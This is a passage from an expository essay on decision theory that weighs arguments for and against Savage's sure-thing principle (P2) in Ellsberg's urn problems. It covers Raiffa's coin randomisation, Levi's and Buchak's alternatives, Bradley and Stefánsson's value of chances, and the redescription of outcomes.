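A prize on yellow doesn't make the $100 on black worth more, but it does change how much you know about your chance of winning, and that knowledge depends on all the winning colours together. The dispute is over whether a reasonable person may care about this. The argument by cases assumes that they may not, so it will persuade only people who already think that each state can be judged separately.

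### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Howard Raiffa, who had felt guilty about violating P2 himself, published an argument for it that doesn't start from the premise that you should ignore the yellow column. You choose between two lotteries, and in each one a fair coin toss decides which of Ellsberg's bets you get.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Chance of winning if the ball is red, black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
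| First | I: red | IV: black or yellow | 1/2 in each case |
| Second | II: black | III: red or yellow | 1/2 in each case |

If the ball is red, for example, the first lottery wins on heads and the second wins on tails. The argument then goes like this:

1. You prefer I to II and IV to III.
2. So you like the first lottery better if the coin lands heads, and also if it lands tails. You should therefore prefer it overall.
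3. But both lotteries give you an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so you should be indifferent between them.

Ellsberg agreed with step 3 and rejected step 2. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains why in his introduction to Ellsberg's thesis. If you describe the states fully, by both the coin and the ball, neither lottery is always better. The first is better on heads and red, and the second is better on heads and black. To get from "better on heads and better on tails" to "better overall", you need to apply the sure-thing principle again, this time to prizes that are themselves ambiguous bets.

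The maxmin scores of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If you score each bet separately and average the results, the first lottery is worth 1/2 and the second only 1/6. But the second lottery also gives you an even chance of winning. If the chance of black is *b*, bet II wins with chance *b* and bet III with chance 1 − *b*, and these average to 1/2 whatever *b* is. Scoring the bets separately misses that each hedges the other.

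The statistician John Pratt made the argument more uncomfortable in a letter to Ellsberg. He used the two-colour urns, but the same point applies here. If you commit to the second lottery and the coin lands heads, you have a bet on black. Since you prefer red to black, you would presumably pay a dollar to switch. If it lands tails, you would pay a dollar to switch to IV. You know this in advance, so you could choose the first lottery and save the dollar.

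Ellsberg answered that he wouldn't pay the dollar. He would value the bet on black more if a fair coin had given it to him than if someone had offered it for reasons he didn't know, even if he didn't suspect the person offering it. He added that he would bet at long odds on how often he would win in a long series of such coin-chosen bets, but not on his wins in a series of bets on the unknown urn alone.

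This answer is consistent, but it requires giving up consequentialism. In Raiffa's problem the event is the toss of the coin. Someone who prefers the first lottery after heads and after tails, but is indifferent before the toss, violates the informal sure-thing principle as well as P2. Ellsberg avoids violating the informal principle because he is also indifferent after the toss. But he then has to value a bet on black differently depending on how he came to hold it, although the coin told him nothing about the urn. So Raiffa's argument doesn't show that violating P2 is contradictory, but it does show that anyone who violates it must give up either the informal sure-thing principle or consequentialism, both of which most people would like to keep. This choice is harder to accept here than when the news is "not yellow", since that news at least concerns the ball.

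### Does it matter whether the coin or the ball comes first?

Raiffa suggests imagining that the ball has already been drawn but is still hidden. If you then toss the coin, it is easy to see that you have an even chance whatever colour the ball is. If you toss the coin first, you are left with a bet on black from an urn that may have no black balls. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes how an ambiguity-averse person who can still change the bet will then want to toss the coin again and again, and may end up taking the known bet after all.

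Many models of ambiguity aversion treat the coin as if you tossed it after the state is settled. A toss then evens out your payoffs across the states, which an ambiguity-averse person likes. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) points out that a toss before the state is settled doesn't do this. It only increases the number of ambiguous events that affect your payoff, so the paper predicts that ambiguity-averse people will dislike it.

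If you have to commit before both the toss and the draw, it is hard to see why their order should matter, since the coin doesn't affect the ball and your chance of winning is one half either way. The order makes a difference only if you can change your bet in between. The economist Sophie Bade proposes that people shouldn't update their beliefs on signals unrelated to the problem, such as a coin toss. A person who follows this rule has no reason to toss again. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), which discusses her proposal, also shows that the question matters in practice, because someone who designs a deliberately ambiguous contract can exploit the other party's ambiguity aversion only if the other party can't randomise.

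Even if the coin works, it helps only people who can choose between complementary bets. Raiffa told his students at Harvard that they could pick the colour. He reported that a typical student might at first offer $35 for a bet on the known urn and $5 for a bet on the unknown one, but that after he explained the coin, they eventually offered the same for both. Ellsberg replied that his own subjects never had a free choice of colour. He guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to offering about $5 for the unknown urn if they could bet only on red, because tossing a coin doesn't make the chance of red less ambiguous.

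Ellsberg thought he would also pay the full price for the unknown urn if he knew that someone had drawn the number of red balls at random. But many of Halevy's participants paid less for an urn filled this way than for the 50–50 urn. So Ellsberg's defence of his own choices doesn't cover everyone who chooses as he did.

### Cutting large decisions down to size

Another argument for P2 is that it lets us break large decisions into small ones. Savage admitted that nobody can choose a policy for a whole life at once, so we have to pick out small problems and solve them separately. Under P2, if two options have the same outcome in some state, you can leave that state out of the comparison without working out what the outcome is. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has argued that we can't reduce large decisions to small ones in this way without the sure-thing principle.

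The businessman who can buy or lease the property needs to think only about what happens if the Republican wins if he follows P2, because buying and leasing pay the same if the Democrat wins. If he violates P2, he can't decide until he knows whether a Democratic win would pay him nothing or $40,000. He may also have to consider every uncertainty in his life unrelated to the property, such as whether his house will flood.

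A violator can reply that the extra work of violating P2 is often small. Under maxmin, a shared payoff doesn't affect the choice when its probability is known, because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options whatever the other probabilities are. If the businessman knows the chance of a flood and values money in proportion to its amount, he can ignore the flood when he compares buying with leasing. Grant and colleagues' weaker condition, decomposability, also allows some problems to be solved one part at a time.

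Expected utility doesn't make small problems completely self-contained either. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth may accept a coin bet with $1,000 in the bank and refuse the same bet with $250, so they need to know how rich they will be in each state where the bet makes a difference. Someone who violates P2 also has to know what happens in the other states. This is a real disadvantage for a method that people are supposed to use, but it doesn't make violating P2 irrational or show that the shared column never matters.

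### Savage's own test

The case against P2 begins with Savage's own test for it. He proposed that when a theory seems to lead you astray, you should think carefully about the example, then either change your choice or accept that the theory is wrong. Savage applied the test to the Allais problem and changed his choice. According to Zappia, Ellsberg admired Savage for exposing his theory to refutation in this way, and used the same test against P2. If careful people keep their choices after considering the conflict, P2 has failed as a norm for them.

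Some of Savage's allies, including the economist Jacob Marschak, held that the norms of reasonable behaviour were a matter for logic, not psychology. Ellsberg agreed that logic can show whether a set of axioms is consistent, but he thought that whether people accept those axioms as authoritative for their own decisions has to be settled by studying people. He considered Savage's axioms "eminently reasonable" but not "uniquely reasonable".

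Ellsberg also knew that a counterexample wouldn't be enough, since people can be stubborn about a mistake. He therefore offered a rule for ambiguous situations and argued that people who use it aren't erratic. Their choices are predictable, their preferences don't form cycles, and they never take an option that another beats in every state. Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage objecting that the rule counts the worst possibilities twice, since your best guess about the urn already includes them. The violator answers that he would bet pennies on his best guess, but wants to know more when the stakes are high.

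The defender has a point if the best guess contains everything the person knows. But two people can have the same best guess of one third for black when one has drawn a thousand balls and the other none. Under Savage's theory, they should choose the same way on a single bet. The violator claims that this difference in evidence should be allowed to affect their choices.

Savage never published a reply. In 1962 he wrote to the statistician Bruno de Finetti that there might be a grain of truth in what Ellsberg was saying, but that he found it hard to get clear about it.

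Experiments haven't settled how many people pass Savage's test, so the test doesn't establish a conclusion about P2 that everyone must accept. It is still evidence against the idea that P2 is as obvious as a law of logic, because some people knowingly stand by their violations of P2, whereas few people who understand a contradiction want to keep it.

### Too little evidence for one set of probabilities

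If your evidence doesn't favour one set of probabilities, should you act as if it did? In 2009 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that this is sometimes less rational than violating Savage's axioms. Their reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Rational beliefs have to be consistent, but they should also have some justification.
2. In some situations the evidence justifies no particular set of probabilities.
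3. Anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if they had one anyway.
4. So to satisfy the axioms in such a situation, you have to act on an arbitrary belief.

Savage's defenders can reply that step 3 is harmless because the theory doesn't require you to claim that black has a probability of one third. It only describes your bets, and you have to bet somehow. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory less appealing, because if the number is arbitrary, consistency with it is a weak reason to follow the theory.

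The case for violating P2 is stronger outside the laboratory than inside it, although nearly all the experiments use urns. In Ellsberg's urn, you know nothing that distinguishes black from yellow, so the symmetry gives you a reason to treat them as equally likely. Most important uncertainties have no such symmetry. Ellsberg mentions the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and it would be hard to identify equally likely cases in any of these.

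Levi also thinks that reasonable people often lack a single set of probabilities, but he concludes that they violate P1, the postulate that you can rank any two acts, rather than P2. In the three-colour urn, a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, and a bet on black has a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Some of the probabilities you allow favour red and others favour black, so you have no overall preference between the bets. You may still pick red, because you have to pick something and its worst case is better. But Levi sees this as a way of choosing when your preferences don't settle the matter, so P2, which is about preferences, doesn't apply to it.

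The dispute is about more than words. Levi's chooser takes the same bets as Ellsberg's when there are two options, but the two can choose differently when there are three. An urn has 100 balls, at least 40 of them red and at least 40 yellow. The amounts here are slightly simplified.

| Option | Red | Yellow | Average if 40 are red | Average if 60 are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +55 | −45 | −5 | +15 |
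| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −45 | +55 | +15 | −5 |

If you have little confidence in your best guess, Ellsberg's rule leads you to choose option 2, which has the best worst case. Levi objects that option 2 is not the best for any mix. With 50 red balls, for instance, options 1 and 3 both average +5. He would rule out any option that is not best under any admissible set of probabilities, and only then compare worst cases.

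Levi's rule also has an odd result. If you have only options 1 and 2, you may choose option 2, because option 1 is best for some mixes and option 2 for others. Once option 3 is added, you must choose option 1 or 3. So you can't find the best of several options by comparing them in pairs, though P1 was meant to secure that kind of consistency. Levi accepts this. His objection to option 2 is a good one, but it isn't clear that his rule is better than giving up P2.

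### Caring about the spread of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends violations of P2 even for people who have definite probabilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that people have to decide for themselves how much they want each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight to give the worse outcomes compared with the better ones. Expected utility fixes the third for everyone, by weighting each outcome only by its probability.

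In Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, you list an act's outcomes from worst to best. You start with the utility of the worst one, then add each improvement in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* represents your attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that you may not get count for less than they do in expected utility.

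Suppose the businessman uses *p*² and values money in proportion to its amount. He gives a probability of 1/3 to a Republican win with a station, 1/6 to a Republican win without one, and 1/2 to a Democratic win.

| Act | Risk-weighted value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| *f* (buy, nothing if the Democrat wins) | (1/3)² × $100,000 = $11,100 | $33,300 |
| *g* (lease, nothing if the Democrat wins) | (1/2)² × $40,000 = $10,000 | $20,000 |
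| *f′* (buy, $40,000 if the Democrat wins) | (5/6)² × $40,000 + (1/3)² × $60,000 = $34,400 | $53,300 |
| *g′* (lease, $40,000 if the Democrat wins) | $40,000 | $40,000 |

He buys in the first pair and leases in the second, which violates P2. He understands the probabilities. He chooses this way because he cares about the lowest payoff each act could give, and the payoff in the shared column affects that.

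A defender of expected utility can say that anyone who dislikes bad outcomes this much should give them a lower utility. But utilities are assigned to individual outcomes, while a guarantee of $40,000 is a feature of the whole act. Ellsberg and Samuelson disagreed over the same point. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have raised a different objection to Buchak's theory, one that supports Briggs. The theory is meant for whole lives, and once you add all the other uncertainties a person faces to the small gambles in the examples, it may no longer lead to the choices it was designed to justify.

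Buchak's theory doesn't justify the urn choices. When there are only two prizes, the risk-weighted value of a bet depends only on the chance of winning, so you always choose the bet you think more likely to win. No single set of probabilities makes both I and IV more likely to win than their alternatives.

### Caring about chances

The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson defend the urn choices in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* by supposing that people value chances for their own sake. They begin with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. You have one thing to give away, and Robbie and Bobbie deserve it equally. Many people would toss a coin to decide who gets it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, one of them gets the thing, just as if you had picked him. If you judge only by who ends up with it, tossing the coin can't be better than picking someone.

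According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the coin is better because it gives each person a chance. More generally, they suggest that a half chance of something good is worth more than half as much as having it for certain. Giving two people a half chance each is then better than giving it to one for certain and leaving the other with no chance.

They apply the same idea to the possible mixes in an urn. A bet on red gives you a 1/3 chance of winning in every mix, while a bet on black gives you a chance between 0 and 2/3, depending on the mix. If each increase in the chance of winning is worth less than the one before, the constant 1/3 is better. The curve resembles the one in the smooth model, but here it has a justification that is supposed to make the choice reasonable.

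Their account also explains why you shouldn't toss the coin again. Suppose it lands in Robbie's favour and you toss once more. Bobbie then has a 3/4 chance overall and Robbie 1/4, so you have spoiled the fairness you tossed it to achieve. This explanation works well for gifts, where the chance you gave someone in the past still seems to matter. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think it works for the urn, since a bettor has no reason to honour the chances she had before the news came. For the urn, they would give up a different assumption, that a plan is worth exactly as much as the single act it amounts to. Betting when you know that news about the ball is coming is then a different problem from having to bet now, so a bettor can make Ellsberg's choices in one and not in the other.

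One difficulty with explaining the preference for red by the value people place on chances is that these are meant to be objective chances. If the ball has already been drawn, as Raiffa imagined, its colour is settled, and the chance that it is black is arguably 0 or 1 whatever the mix was. Most people would probably still prefer to bet on red. If so, they care about what they know, and the value of chances explains only part of their preference.

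Statisticians' habit of choosing samples at random also fits badly with P2. Under expected utility, the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the options it might pick, so it can never be better than the best of them. Savage accepted that his ideal reasoner wouldn't need to randomise, and attributed the habit to the need to convince other people and guard against one's own biases. Ellsberg suspected that there was more to it, since a statistician can know how often a random sample will mislead without knowing how misleading any particular sample might be.

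### Why the coin problem has few defenders

Each of these defences relies on something the urn bettor can care about, such as a guarantee, a known chance or a modest claim about her evidence. None of them works for the students who accepted Tversky and Shafir's second bet after a win and after a loss, but refused it when they didn't know the result of the first. The coins are fair, so there is no ambiguity or shortage of evidence. Refusing doesn't give the students a steadier chance of anything, and it doubles their chance of finishing behind.

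Buchak's theory is the most promising, because it allows violations when the chances are known. But it doesn't help someone who dislikes risk and values money in proportion to its amount. For such a person:

- Accepting after a known win is better if *r*(½) is more than 1/3, and the same is true after a known loss.
- Accepting without knowing is better if *r*(¾) + *r*(¼) − *r*(½) is more than 1/3.

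Someone who dislikes risk has a function *r* that bends upwards, like *p*². For any such function, *r*(¾) + *r*(¼) is at least twice *r*(½). So if *r*(½) is more than 1/3, the second condition holds too, and anyone who accepts in both known cases should accept without knowing. With *p*², the violation goes the other way. The person refuses after a win and after a loss, since *r*(½) is 1/4, which is less than 1/3, but accepts without knowing, since 9/16 + 1/16 − 1/4 is 3/8, which is more than 1/3. This makes some sense, because a second bet can cancel a loss on the first, and someone who already knows the first result no longer has that protection.

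The bettor can also keep the informal principle by giving up consequentialism, whereas the students' choices contradict the principle directly. The students mostly followed it when they saw their answers side by side, so they don't seem to have been defending a position.

### Feelings about a hidden result

One remaining defence is that the students may have been responding to feelings that the payoff table leaves out. Perhaps a gamble is more unpleasant when you don't know how the last one went.

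The second bet is worth $50 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount, so the unpleasantness would have to outweigh that. It would have to come only from accepting, since refusing leaves you equally ignorant of the first result. It would also have to be remarkably strong for something so brief, because you learn the first result as soon as you decide. And it would have to disappear when the first bet paid either $600 or $300, since people weren't put off by not knowing the result then.

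Feelings about losing are a more plausible reason for refusing the second bet. If losses weigh more than gains and you consider the second bet alone while the first result is unknown, as in Tversky and Shafir's account, you may refuse it even though you would accept it after a known win or a known loss.

These feelings explain the refusal but don't justify it. By the time the second coin lands, you will know how the first one landed, and you will feel as you would have if you had known all along. Someone who considers how they will feel at that point should therefore accept the second bet. People refuse because they imagine the second bet as if it were the only one, and so mispredict their own feelings.

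The same is true of the students who paid $5 to put off the decision about Hawaii. They would know their exam result before they got on the plane, so the holiday would be a celebration or a consolation whether or not they had waited to buy it.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Someone who wants to keep both P2 and the urn choices can redescribe the outcomes instead. Suppose the bettor minds having taken a bet with unknown chances, and this lowers her utility by a tenth of the utility of winning. If she thinks the three colours equally likely, bets I to IV have expected utilities of 0.33, 0.23, 0.57 and 0.67, so she maximises expected utility by choosing I and IV. She doesn't violate P2 either, because the bets in each pair no longer have the same outcome on yellow. For example, if yellow is drawn, bet III pays "$100 from a bet with unknown chances" and bet IV pays "$100 from a bet with known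 chances".

This defense would excuse any violation of P2. If every outcome includes the name of the chosen act, no two acts ever have the same outcome in any state, so P2 never applies and every ranking of acts satisfies it. For example, someone could prefer red to black only when the prize on yellow is an odd number of dollars and still satisfy P2.

The redescription also creates a problem for Savage's theorem. The theorem assumes that, for every outcome, some act gives that outcome in every state. So there would have to be an act certain to give you "$100 from a bet with unknown chances", which makes no sense.

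The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out irrelevant distinctions, such as whether the yellow prize is an odd number. But it also means you can't use P2 to find out whether the urn choices are rational, because you first have to decide whether it is rational to care about knowing your chances. The choices violate P2 only if it isn't, since otherwise the outcomes count as different. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open which description of the outcomes is better, because their argument depends on the claim that people may reasonably care about chances.

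A redescription can still have content if it implies something about other choices. If the bettor minds having turned down known chances, she should no longer mind betting on unknown ones when no known bet is on offer. If she minds ignorance itself, she should be willing to pay to learn the mix even after her bet is settled. Experiments could test either claim. The students' supposed dislike of betting blind also implies something testable, and the results of the $600-or-$300 version count against it.
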